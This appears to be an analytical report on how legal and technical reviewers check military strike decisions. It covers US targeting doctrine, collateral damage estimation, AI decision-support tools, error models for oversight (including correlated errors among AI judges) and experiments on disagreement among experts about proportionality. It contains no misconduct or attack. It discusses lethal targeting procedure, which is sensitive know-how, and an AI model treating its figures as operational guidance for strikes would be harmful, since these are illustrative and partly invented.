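# Embedding specialist reviewers in high-stakes AI-assisted decisions: evidence from military targeting

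## How a strike is decided and who reviews it

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, pick a means of attacking it and decide whether to go ahead. In the US armed forces and many others, lawyers, imagery analysts and weapons specialists work on a proposed strike before the commander decides whether to approve it, and part of their job is to tell the commander about any problems with it. They are *specialist reviewers*, legal or technical experts whom an organisation places inside a decision process to check a proposed decision before anyone carries it out.

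Embedding specialist reviewers matters outside the military because software now prepares many consequential decisions, and one obvious safeguard is to put an expert beside the person who approves them. US forces have done something close to this for more than thirty years, often with minutes to decide. Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates how a reviewer's presence affects the number of mistaken strikes. Estimating that effect means combining strike records, investigations, experiments and the reviewers' own accounts, which first requires knowing each person's role in a strike decision.

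The *approving commander* is the officer with authority to order a strike, who may accept or reject advice. A *legal adviser* is a lawyer who advises a commander on the law governing an operation; in US forces this is a *judge advocate*, or JAG. A *technical adviser* is a non-legal specialist in the targeting process, such as an imagery analyst, a collateral damage analyst, a civilian-harm adviser or an AI specialist. Procedures differ between countries. For example, the United States has recorded a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine because US forces define a "target" more narrowly. This section describes the US procedure because much of it is public.

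### A planned strike

Suppose intelligence staff believe that a warehouse across the road from some houses holds rockets. If nobody expects the rockets to move soon, the warehouse goes through *deliberate targeting*, the process for strikes that staff plan in advance. Huntley (2022), in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, draws on ten years of advising US special operations task forces as a Navy judge advocate and writes that this planning happens days, weeks or months ahead. *Dynamic targeting* is the process for targets that forces find and attack within minutes or hours.

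The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual from the most senior US military officers, divides targeting into six phases, which overlap in practice. The commander sets objectives; staff develop and rank targets; staff match weapons to targets; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the mission; and analysts assess the result.

Before anyone proposes a specific target, the commander issues guidance on which kinds of target matter, what counts as identifying one, and who may approve what. An analyst who thinks a warehouse fits that guidance nominates it and opens an electronic folder. Other staff add imagery, coordinates, an account of how the building serves the enemy, and legal notes. Once the folder meets a set standard of detail, the warehouse joins a list of candidates.

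Everyone later in the chain works from that folder, so its weaknesses matter. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) describes the weaknesses of each source (IHL is international humanitarian law, the law of war). A photograph captures one moment and cannot show the inside of a building. Drone video covers a narrow field, so it misses people just outside the frame. An intercepted call shows what the speaker believes, which may be false. The imagery analyst says what a picture supports and how firmly, for example whether it shows a missile support vehicle or a large civilian van. The meaning of that assessment can be lost before it reaches the commander. US intelligence analysts may write "likely" for something they put at 55 per cent, and Voss notes that operations staff use different standards for such words.

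The commander needs *positive identification*, meaning reasonable certainty that the thing to be attacked is the lawful target it is thought to be. In *Guest Post*, a summary of research based on interviews, official documents and leaked files, the law professor Gregory McNeal writes that a strike does not happen if identification fails, and that an object is presumed civilian when there is doubt.

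If the commander sees a high risk that analysts have mischaracterised the warehouse, or thinks civilians may be using it too, the staff can ask the national intelligence agencies to vet it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and leave less attention for the risky ones. Expert review is therefore scarce even in the slow process, and somebody has to ration it. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if the agencies have doubts.

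A validation board or similar body then considers whether hitting the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the *rules of engagement*, the orders that set out when forces may use force. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list or, if there are conditions on striking it, on a restricted list. Hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places are on a separate no-strike list. Subordinate commands choose from the target lists for a coming period, usually the one covered by a single air tasking order, and staff merge their choices into one ranking, which the joint force commander or a delegate approves. A coordination board commonly does a final review of the plan for the next 24 hours. On the day, crews and operations staff still have to confirm that the target is at the location given in its folder, and they must call off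 the attack if it is plainly no longer a lawful target.

### Predicting civilian harm

Before a strike is approved, analysts must predict how much harm a given weapon would do to civilians if used on a given target. They use a stepwise method called *collateral damage estimation*. To qualify, they take a five-day course of about 40 hours, including 12 hours of practical exercises, according to the syllabus of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) gives a detailed public account of the method, though a July 2024 edition is now in force.

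The method consists of five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected buildings or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still achieve the strike's aim? If not, how many civilian casualties should the commander expect? Is that harm excessive compared with the advantage gained, or does the decision belong at a higher level of command?

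For the second question the analyst uses a *collateral effects radius*, the distance within which a given warhead poses more than an accepted risk. It allows both for how far the blast or fragments reach and for how far off the weapon may land. The miss distance combines two errors. CE90 is the radius around the aim point within which 90 per cent of munitions should land. TLE90 is the radius around the recorded coordinates within which the target really lies 90 per cent of the time. The total error is

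TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

so with errors of 3 and 4 metres (invented figures) the total is 5 metres. The analyst draws the full radius around the warehouse and looks for anything civilian inside the line.

If there is nothing, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If there is something, the analyst repeats the estimate at the next level, with more specific data and tighter restrictions on the weapon. At the first three of the five levels, the accepted risk is a less than 10 per cent chance of serious wounds to an unprotected person standing in the open. Level 4 assumes that civilians have taken cover indoors, and the test changes to less than 1 per cent structural damage to their buildings. This level generally requires guided bombs to have a fuze that sets off the warhead underground or inside the target. Planners can also move the aim point or change the direction of attack. McNeal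 gives the example of a 1,000-pound bomb that would kill everyone in two adjoining rooms and spare a third. A 500-pound bomb, or a detonation in the far corner of the first room, might spare the second as well.

If the houses are still inside the line, the analyst goes to level 5 and estimates casualties, using population tables and what the staff know about when people are at home. Under the 2015 rules, an estimate above the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value* sent the decision up the chain of command. The value varied widely. McNeal reports that in Iraq around 2005, a strike needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or higher if staff expected 30 or more civilian casualties. In Afghanistan around 2010, the figure was one. The cut-off determined who made the decision, not whether the strike was lawful. The Pentagon removed it from doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. The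 publication also quotes Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who objected that without a cut-off or something like it, nothing forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable.

The legal test is *proportionality*, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Estimation covers only the harm side of that comparison, and it leaves out unpredictable passers-by, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions, which could be most of the danger when the target is a warehouse full of rockets. It also takes the target's identity as given, so an analyst can produce a sound estimate for the wrong building. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the first of the five questions to reflect that positive identification is not primarily the damage analyst's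 responsibility. According to a footnote in the same edition, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

Two other groups of technical advisers contribute to the estimate. If time permits, imagery analysts judge whether a nearby structure is habitable and what people use it for. If the structures are tents and nobody can establish who lives in them, the analyst applies the population density of poor rural housing. Civilian-harm advisers bring knowledge of the people around the target. The 2018 doctrine assigns this work to the civil-military staff, who identify civil considerations and advise on protecting civilians and protected sites. They need to contribute early. Voss observes that commanders' lists of priority intelligence questions rarely cover civilian objects, so forces collect less information about them, and no adviser can fill that gap on the day of the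 strike.

### What the lawyer is asked

Judge advocates can be involved at almost any of these points. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Integration of Legal Support in the Air Operations Center*, they examine strategy for legal constraints and review proposed targets, tactics and weapons during planning. On the operations floor, they check the data behind an identification and whether the right authority has approved the strike. The doctrine's reasons for integrating them fully are to keep orders from accidentally allowing unlawful acts and from needlessly restricting lawful ones, so a lawyer's job includes telling a commander that something is allowed.

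The lawyer first asks whether the warehouse is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and that destroying it would bring a definite advantage. The lawyer then considers proportionality and whether any feasible precaution would reduce the harm. Huntley recalls that much of the work was asking questions, such as how old the information was, how reliable the source was, and what tied the building to the enemy. Making an analyst set out "specific and articulable facts" tended either to confirm the case or to expose a gap in it. In Huntley's view, the lawyer is not an expert on intelligence or weapons and should not overrule those who are, but has to understand their work well enough to give more than a guess. That requires being present at planning meetings and on the operations floor, and a judge advocate who sits in an office waiting for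 questions "has failed".

Huntley also states that judge advocates do not approve targets and have no veto, and that their presence does not guarantee compliance with the law. The commander makes the decision and is responsible for it. Air Force doctrine likewise leaves the final decision to the commander.

Lawyers formally advise and commanders decide, but either may still show *deference*, which means giving way to another's judgement because of rank, expertise or apparent authority, without testing the reasons. A lawyer may give way to a senior officer who plainly wants the strike, and a commander may treat legal advice as permission. Interviews with military lawyers include examples of commanders asking "can we go ahead?", although lawyers have no power to authorise a strike.

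### When there are only minutes

Now suppose a drone operator sees men load rockets onto a truck and drive off. Unlike the warehouse, the truck has no folder. Staff work through six quick steps: they detect the truck (find), establish its identity and position (fix), keep a sensor on it (track), decide whether and how to strike it (target), strike it (engage), and look at the result (assess). The fourth step includes nearly all the work that required boards and took days for the warehouse: validation, the legal check, the choice of weapon, the damage estimate and the approval.

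A strike cell, staffed around the clock, has most of the specialists who sit on a targeting board, including a lawyer. The same legal standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail before they attack it. To save time, commanders define in advance which targets count as urgent and delegate authority to approve strikes on them. Some strikes combine deliberate and dynamic targeting. For an "on-call" target, staff plan the strike in advance and carry it out when the target appears.

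In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* (2021), the geographer Craig Jones draws on interviews with more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other military personnel to show how quickly a strike can be approved. At one special operations headquarters in Baghdad during the war against Islamic State, each person who had to clear a strike had a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. The commander authorised the strike when all the paddles showed green, which an official who worked there told Jones sometimes took seconds. One recollection cannot establish a typical time, and staff may have done much of the checking before anyone raised a paddle. But Jones puts the share of dynamic targets in that campaign, from 2014, at about 85 per cent, so the fast process was the usual one.

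Damage estimation also becomes less thorough. In a *field* estimate, the aircrew, a forward observer or the controller who directs aircraft from the ground judges the likely damage and typically reports it by voice. In their instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a degraded form of the method that can increase risk. A moving truck adds uncertainty because nobody knows exactly where it will be when the weapon arrives. The instruction also bars anyone from using the estimate as the sole justification for delaying fire on a lawful military target, which limits a damage analyst's ability to delay a strike.

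Strikes that troops call for in self-defence get the least review. Huntley explains that such a strike often needs no formal damage estimate, and that the most senior person on the ground may have authority that would otherwise require a general. A lawyer is usually present in the operations centre that coordinates the aircraft, but not with the person making the decision. Proportionality and the duty to take feasible precautions still apply. If someone claims that a distant vehicle shows "hostile intent", Huntley would want to know whether anyone has intercepted the occupants discussing an attack, whether the vehicle came from a known bomb factory, and whether it has carried fighters before. Answering those questions takes time, and the troops asking for help may die during the delay.

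### How lawyers came into the room

None of this existed for most of the history of air power. Jones, writing for the Lieber Institute, says that lawyers in Vietnam generally had no part in targeting and were literally locked out of the control rooms where officers chose targets. That began to change after the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which US troops killed more than 300 civilians. An Army investigation named poor training in the laws of war among the causes, and the Defense Department responded with a Law of War Program that gave lawyers a role in training and in drafting rules of engagement. A new speciality, operational law, developed around this work. Its early advocates had to win over officers who blamed legal restraints for the defeat in Vietnam. They argued that many of those restraints had been political and that the law gave commanders rights as well as duties.

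Article 82 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires states to have legal advisers available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on applying the Conventions and the Protocol, and on the instruction that armed forces should receive. The article defines neither phrase, so a state with a few lawyers at headquarters and a state with one on every operations floor could both claim to comply. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

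The Gulf War of 1990–91 was the first in which US lawyers systematically advised on air targets. They worked from Florida and from bunkers in Riyadh, vetting planned strikes. Their position was not yet secure, and a prominent air force planner had one removed from the targeting cell after a clash of personalities. After 2001 their presence became routine. The air operations centre in Qatar ran much of the air war in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the military moved the lawyers' sleeping quarters there closer to the operations floor so they could reach it within minutes. One lawyer told Jones of advising on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone. Israel seems to have made the change later, since a former Israeli military lawyer recalled that having a lawyer in an operational planning meeting was "unheard of" in the 1990s.

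### Where AI enters

An *AI decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or recommends options while a person keeps the formal decision. In 2018, doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff already classed targeting automation as decision support and told commanders to automate steps of the targeting cycle where possible, while still requiring due diligence in analysis. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023 and places them at the stages where targets are identified, selected and nominated. The US counterpart is the Maven Smart System.

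At the start of the process for the warehouse, software might flag the building from imagery and intercepts, rank it against other candidates and propose it for the list, work that would otherwise take analysts hours or days. For the truck, software would shorten the find and fix steps. Validation, legal review and approval can stay the same on paper, with the same people holding the same powers.

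If nominations arrive faster and the number of lawyers and damage analysts stays the same, each target gets less of their time. The lawyer's most useful question, why the warehouse looks like a rocket store, also becomes harder to answer. An analyst who accepted a system's flag may have little to offer beyond the flag, unlike one who spent a week studying the building. Psychologists call the danger *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other available evidence that it is wrong. Dorsey and Bo similarly argue against treating these systems as harmless aids, because cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort oversight even where a human formally decides. Their case study relies on reported use, so it is better evidence of where the risk lies than of how often it occurs. Commanders could also use the hours saved in searching to check each target more closely,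 but the formal procedure does not require this.

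## When a second reviewer reduces error, in theory

An expert beside the commander prevents a mistaken strike only if the mistake shows up in the expert's information, the expert notices it, and the commander acts on the warning. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, an interdisciplinary framework for human oversight, that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Putting a number on each condition gives a simple model.

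### The model

Suppose staff propose N strikes and a share p of them are wrong, for example because analysts have mistaken a family's van for a missile support vehicle. A share v of those errors is *visible* to the reviewer, meaning that something in the reviewer's information conflicts with the proposal. The reviewer catches a visible error with probability c, and the commander acts on the warning with probability f. The expected number of errors that go through is

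N · p · (1 − v · c · f)

The figures in the table below are invented for illustration: 1,000 proposals, 2 per cent of them wrong, and a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of visible errors.

| Situation | v | c | f | Errors that go through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | – | – | – | 20 |
| All errors visible, all warnings heeded | 100% | 60% | 100% | 8 |
| A quarter visible, all warnings heeded | 25% | 60% | 100% | 17 |
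| A quarter visible, half the warnings heeded | 25% | 60% | 50% | 18.5 on average |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but in the last row review removes only 7.5 per cent of errors. An organisation that tested the reviewer on exercises with all the evidence available would record a 60 per cent catch rate, and might expect review to remove most errors. More training would not help much in the last row. Raising c to 90 per cent still leaves 17.75 errors, whereas doubling either v or f leaves 17.

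The total also grows with N. If software lets staff propose twice as many strikes and nothing else changes, twice as many errors go through, so the software would have to halve p to keep the total the same.

But other things usually do change, starting with the time for each case. If ten reviewers share 1,000 cases over 24 hours, all on duty throughout, they have 14.4 minutes for each, while a single reviewer would have 1.44 minutes, or about 86 seconds. A lawyer with 14 minutes can ask some of Huntley's questions about how old the information is and where it came from, but one with 86 seconds can probably read only a summary. Having less time lowers c. It also lowers v, because finding a fact that conflicts with the folder often means looking outside it.

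If all ten reviewers looked at every case, each would again have only 1.44 minutes per case. Whether ten quick looks are better than one careful look depends on how similar the ten reviewers' mistakes are.

### Errors that reviewers share

If reviewers err independently, a second one catches many of the errors the first misses. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the standard calculation: if each inspector finds 70 per cent of faults, two independent inspectors find 91 per cent between them and three find 97.3 per cent. Cymek adds that people who check the same work can rarely be considered fully independent.

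One reason is *shared-source error*, an error that the reviewer cannot see because the reviewer relies on the same data as the person or system under review. Suppose a clinic has moved into the warehouse and nobody has updated the folder. The imagery analyst, the damage analyst and the lawyer can all do their jobs well and still approve the strike. (The database error linked to the strike at Minab in Iran, which a later section covers, seems to be of this kind.)

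In the example where a quarter of errors are visible, a second independent reviewer reduces the number of errors that get through from 17 to 15.8. Adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 15, because 15 of the errors are invisible to all of them. A single reviewer with better information, who could see half the errors, would let 14 through.

Even visible errors may fool several reviewers at once, if they had the same training or make the same assumptions. Researchers can measure this overlap more easily in AI models than in lawyers, because they can put the same thousand questions to many models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did this with nine language models acting as judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A standard formula converts k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

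k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Here r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39 in this panel, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1/r, or about 2.6, independent judges.

Using different kinds of model does not reliably prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The researchers had predicted that models from the same family would make more similar errors than models from different families, but their main dataset did not show this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the more capable models of the time made more similar mistakes. None of these models was reviewing strikes, so the numbers do not apply to targeting staff, but the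 findings are a reason not to count a second AI system as a fully independent check on the first.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI review of computer code, argues that using different kinds of reviewer makes their errors less correlated but does not give them anything to check the work against. Without a statement of what the code should do, any reviewer can only compare code with code. In targeting, the equivalent of that statement is information from outside the folder, such as new drone footage or a current list of working clinics, which a second lawyer reading the same folder cannot provide.

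### When checkers count on each other

After the attacks of September 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure in three ways. An extra guard might be working for the attackers, an example of a *common-mode error*, a single fault that defeats all the safeguards together. Guards might make less effort because they expect colleagues to cover for them, which Sagan called *social shirking*. And people who feel well protected might take more risks, or *overcompensate*.

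Whether adding guards helps depends on how much it makes each guard shirk. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force as a whole peaks at about 84 per cent with two guards and falls to zero with six. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, instead multiplies each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every addition. The force then reaches about 92 per cent with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100 per cent and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Bunn concluded that theory alone cannot settle which curve is right, and that sites should find out from exercises with mock attackers.

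By the same arithmetic, if one reviewer working alone catches 60 per cent of visible errors, two independent reviewers together do better only if each still catches more than about 37 per cent.

In the laboratory, adding a second reviewer has reduced error under some conditions but not others. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automated process while doing other tasks. Those who shared the checking with a partner, and expected only the team to be evaluated, individually found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, this loss disappeared and pairs found more failures than people working alone.

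Cymek had people search images for rare targets as their only task, and pairs did clearly better than people working alone. In one experiment, the person who went second could see marks that a partner had supposedly made. These second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, against 8.9 for those who went first, though they were not significantly quicker than people working alone. In the final block of images, pairs found about six of nine targets and people working alone found about three. Cymek suggests that the heavier workload in earlier studies made people rely more on their partners. If so, shared checking works less well on a busy operations floor than in a quiet office.

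People may also rely on machines. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had students inspect circuit boards after a reliable robot had marked the defects. These students found on average 3.3 of the five defects that the robot missed, while students working alone found 4.2 of the same five. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board, so the difference was probably in how attentively they looked. A record that a lawyer opened every file in a folder would not show how attentively the lawyer read them.

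Don Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because its switches were upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that having so many checkers was part of the problem, but this is a guess. If the reviewers all worked from the same drawings, an error in those drawings would explain the crash equally well.

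Overcompensation affects p rather than c. Analysts who know that a lawyer will look at every nomination may send forward weaker ones. If only a quarter of errors are visible and commanders heed every warning, review removes 15 per cent of errors, so a rise in p from 2 per cent to about 2.4 per cent would cancel the benefit. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found that overcompensation alone did not make security worse, but the results of such a simulation mostly follow from the modeller's assumptions. Review could also lower p. Cymek's first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their marks, spent slightly longer on each image than people working alone, though the difference just missed statistical significance. If analysts prepare folders more carefully because a lawyer will question them, review prevents errors even when the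 lawyer doesn't object to any strikes.

### How readily a reviewer should object

A reviewer who objected to everything would catch every error, visible or not. The model therefore needs a cost side. If the reviewer objects to a sound proposal with probability a, and the commander cannot tell good warnings from bad ones, the number of sound decisions wrongly stopped is

N · (1 − p) · a · f

Signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for judgements from uncertain evidence, links a to c. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. They separate *sensitivity*, how well someone can tell errors from sound outputs, from *response bias*, how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the average strength of the warning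 signs in wrong cases and in sound ones. The reviewer has a threshold and objects when the signs exceed it.

A simple accuracy score mixes up how well people tell signals from noise with how readily they say yes. The OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of two people who are equally good at telling them apart, each with a d′ of 2. The first catches 84 per cent of signals and raises false alarms on 16 per cent of the other cases. The second says yes more readily, catching 98 per cent of signals but raising false alarms on 50 per cent of the other cases.

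A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who checks the same 1,000 proposals must still choose a threshold for objecting, even if every error is visible and every warning is heeded. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which models a person and an automated system classifying possible targets, uses the standard result that the best threshold depends on the share of signals, the sensitivity and how bad each kind of error is relative to the other. If p is the share of proposals that are wrong, and one wrong strike is as bad as w wrongly stopped ones, the reviewer should object when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/(p · w) times as likely to come from a wrong proposal as from a sound one.

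| Threshold for objecting | Errors caught, of 20 | Sound strikes stopped, of 980 | Value of w that makes it the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3.4 | 2 | 1 |
| High | 12 | 40 | 11 |
| Neutral | 16.8 | 155 | 49 |
| Low | 19.5 | 490 | about 360 |

A reviewer who thinks stopping a sound strike is as bad as allowing a wrong one should let more than 16 of the 20 wrong strikes go ahead, because sound proposals outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. The 60 per cent catch rate in the earlier example fits a reviewer who thinks one wrong strike is as bad as 11 wrongly stopped ones. Any threshold implies such a ratio, though few armed forces would want to publish theirs. The table also oversimplifies the effect of an objection, which may only delay a strike or lead staff to choose a smaller bomb.

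False alarms also affect f. At the 60 per cent catch rate, with only a quarter of errors visible, the commander receives about 43 warnings, of which three are right. A commander who suspected this might reasonably begin to discount the lawyer's advice. The suspicion is hard to check, though, because the commander may never learn whether a cancelled strike would have been sound.

The share of errors can change the threshold too. Cymek describes a *low-prevalence effect* in baggage screening and mammography: people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. A more accurate AI system would lower p, and its reviewers might then miss a larger share of the remaining errors. Airports try to counter the effect by adding fake weapons to X-ray images, and a headquarters could in principle plant bad folders among the real ones.

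Reviewers who know what the machine recommended have another reason to shift their threshold. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person with an automated classifier should be more willing to identify a target when the classifier reports one and less willing when it does not. Some reliance on a machine is therefore rational, and a later section covers how far people exceed that level in experiments. But this holds only if the reviewer has separate evidence. A reviewer who looks at the same image as the classifier and also gives weight to the classifier's output counts that image twice.

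One way round this is to have the person and the machine judge separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a procedure in which a second person decides only when the first person and the AI disagree. If all three are right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, the procedure is right 89.6 per cent of the time. The second person sees only 32 per cent of cases, so they can spend about three times as long on each as they could if they reviewed every case. The procedure does not reduce shared-source errors, because a person and a machine with the same bad data will tend to agree.

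All of this assumes that someone can tell which proposals were wrong. For identification, that is possible in principle, because the warehouse either held rockets or did not. Proportionality is harder. Langer and colleagues point out that people who look for unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness, and reviewers likewise need a standard for excessive harm. If the reviewer and the commander don't agree on one, they can disagree about whether an objection caught an error or was a false alarm.

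## Experiments on expert judgements of proportionality

A commander could rely on a lawyer's view that a strike would cause excessive harm if most lawyers trained in the law of war would agree. Researchers have tested whether experts agree by asking many of them about the same hypothetical strikes. The experts generally understood the rule of proportionality but disagreed widely about how much harm it allows.

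The wording of the rule explains part of the disagreement. Additional Protocol I gives no unit for either civilian harm or military advantage. Sari (2025), in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, notes that lawyers have long debated how to measure and compare the two, and where harm becomes excessive. They also dispute when the rule applies. In 2024 the legal scholar Luigi Daniele argued that civilian harm falls outside the rule if an attack would affect at least as many civilians or civilian objects as military targets, because the harm is then no longer "incidental". On this view, bombing the rocket warehouse and wrecking three houses across the road would be unlawful regardless of the military advantage. Sari calls this a radical re-reading of the law and would weigh the houses against the rockets.

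Lawyers also have less help assessing military advantage than civilian harm. Damage analysts can give them a casualty estimate, but there is no equivalent figure for military advantage. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025) adds that academic writing often examines civilian harm but lacks a thorough analysis of the advantage.

### Agreement among experts

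In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 US and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the US public. Everyone read about two wartime situations and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

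The researchers judged reliability by three tests: *convergence* (different experts give similar answers to the same case), *sensitivity* (answers change when relevant facts change) and *robustness* (answers resist bias). Their main conclusions concern the first two. Academics and officers did well on sensitivity and understood the principle of proportionality in the abstract, while laypeople did not do well. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves.

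Experts can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose five lawyers consider the strike on the warehouse, and the most civilian deaths they would accept are 1, 3, 8, 20 and 50 (invented figures). Suppose also that all five would accept more deaths if the warehouse held twice as many rockets, so they are all sensitive to the facts. None would object to a strike that staff expected to kill no civilians, and all would object if staff expected 60 civilian deaths. At ten expected deaths, three would object and two would not, so the advice the commander received would depend on which lawyer was on shift.

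In symbols, each lawyer accepts a strike if

H ≤ k · A

where H is the expected civilian harm, A is the military advantage and k is the amount of harm that a unit of advantage can justify. Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute that the team had hoped experts would help them arrive at such a coefficient, but the experts could not. Lawyers may also disagree about A, which Sulitzeanu-Kenan called a matter of subjective judgement.

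Answers differed considerably between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers, and Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than US officers did. The team published this survey three years before the war in Gaza began in October 2023, and the answers are not evidence of how either force conducts strikes.

The poor result for laypeople may depend on the task. *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, an experiment with 3,000 US citizens, varied the cause of a war and the features of individual attacks. Participants' preferences did reflect demands of international law, such as attacking military rather than civilian targets. People may find it easier to say which of two attacks is worse than how many deaths would make an attack unacceptable.

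### Facts and political views

An earlier experiment shows which facts change a lawyer's judgement, and by how much. For *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) recruited 331 Israeli legal experts in the summer of 2013. Half were law graduates studying for a master's degree and half worked in the public or private sector. Each expert read one of 16 versions of a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza, and judged whether it was proportionate.

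The versions combined four descriptions of the goal with four descriptions of the risk to people's rights. In the table, each change within a group is relative to the previous version.

| Change to the plan | Change in the probability of a "proportionate" verdict | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | | |
| The aim is to prevent an attack, not to punish | +20.0 points | Yes |
| The attack to be prevented would be more severe | −1.2 points | No |
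| The targets are also more senior | +7.6 points | No |
| **Risk to rights** | | |
| The plan states that capture is not feasible | +13.6 points | Borderline |
| The targets' car is outside the urban area | +23.7 points | Yes |
| The targets ride a motorcycle, so there is less risk of killing a passenger | +1.9 points | No |

The experts cared whether the strike would prevent an attack, but there is no sign that they cared how bad the attack would be. This surprised the researchers, because the size of the threat is central to assessing military advantage. They suggest that the wording or the sample size may explain the result. Only about 80 people read each description of the goal, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

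Political views mattered about as much as the facts of the plan. Participants placed themselves on a five-point scale from right to left, which in Israel largely separates hawks from doves on the Arab-Israeli conflict. For an average plan, the probability of a "proportionate" verdict was 91 per cent among hawks, 78 per cent in the centre and 52 per cent among doves. The 39-point gap between hawks and doves was as large as the combined effect of all three changes to the risk: ruling out capture, moving the strike away from the city and replacing the car with a motorcycle.

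Hawks and doves nevertheless responded to the facts in much the same way. In signal detection terms, they seem to have had similar sensitivity but different thresholds for objecting. The researchers could assign facts at random but not political views, so other differences between hawks and doves might explain part of the gap. Political views also leave much of the disagreement unexplained. On the averages above, two randomly chosen doves could disagree about the same plan up to half the time, compared with about a sixth for two hawks.

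A more structured legal test did not help much. In 2006 the Israeli Supreme Court held that, besides passing the weighing of harm against advantage, a targeted killing must be a suitable way to achieve its purpose, and there must be no less harmful way, such as an arrest. When Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues counted a plan as proportionate only if it passed every step, approval fell by either 24 or 31 percentage points (their figures are inconsistent). But the verdicts did not follow the facts more closely, and their link to political views was, if anything, slightly stronger. The researchers calculated all these verdicts from one set of answers per person, so they did not compare lawyers who had a checklist with lawyers who had none. Still, the result suggests that a longer checklist could make lawyers object more often without making them agree with one another.

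### What a lawyer's answer tells the commander

Disagreement matters less in clear cases. In a report for the think tank Chatham House, quoted in a Just Security article, Emanuela-Chiara Gillard writes that the expected harm is clearly excessive in some situations and clearly not in others. For example, bombing a lone fuel tanker in a crowded city would be excessive. Experiments built around dilemmas therefore probably overstate how often two lawyers would disagree about real strikes. Misjudged proportionality is also rarely the recorded cause of civilian harm, as a later section explains.

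In a close case, a "yes" or "no" depends as much on the lawyer as on the strike. The lawyer's reasons are more useful, particularly if they suggest a way to reduce the harm. Staff can rerun the damage estimate to check whether a smaller bomb would spare the houses, but no calculation can establish whether three deaths are too many. The law professor Amichai Cohen, responding to the 2020 results for the Israel Democracy Institute, similarly recommended focusing on the process before an attack and the investigation after it. Sari also thinks efforts to strengthen the law should focus on precautions. At the conference that drafted Additional Protocol I, states agreed to include the proportionality rule only after tying it to precautionary duties.

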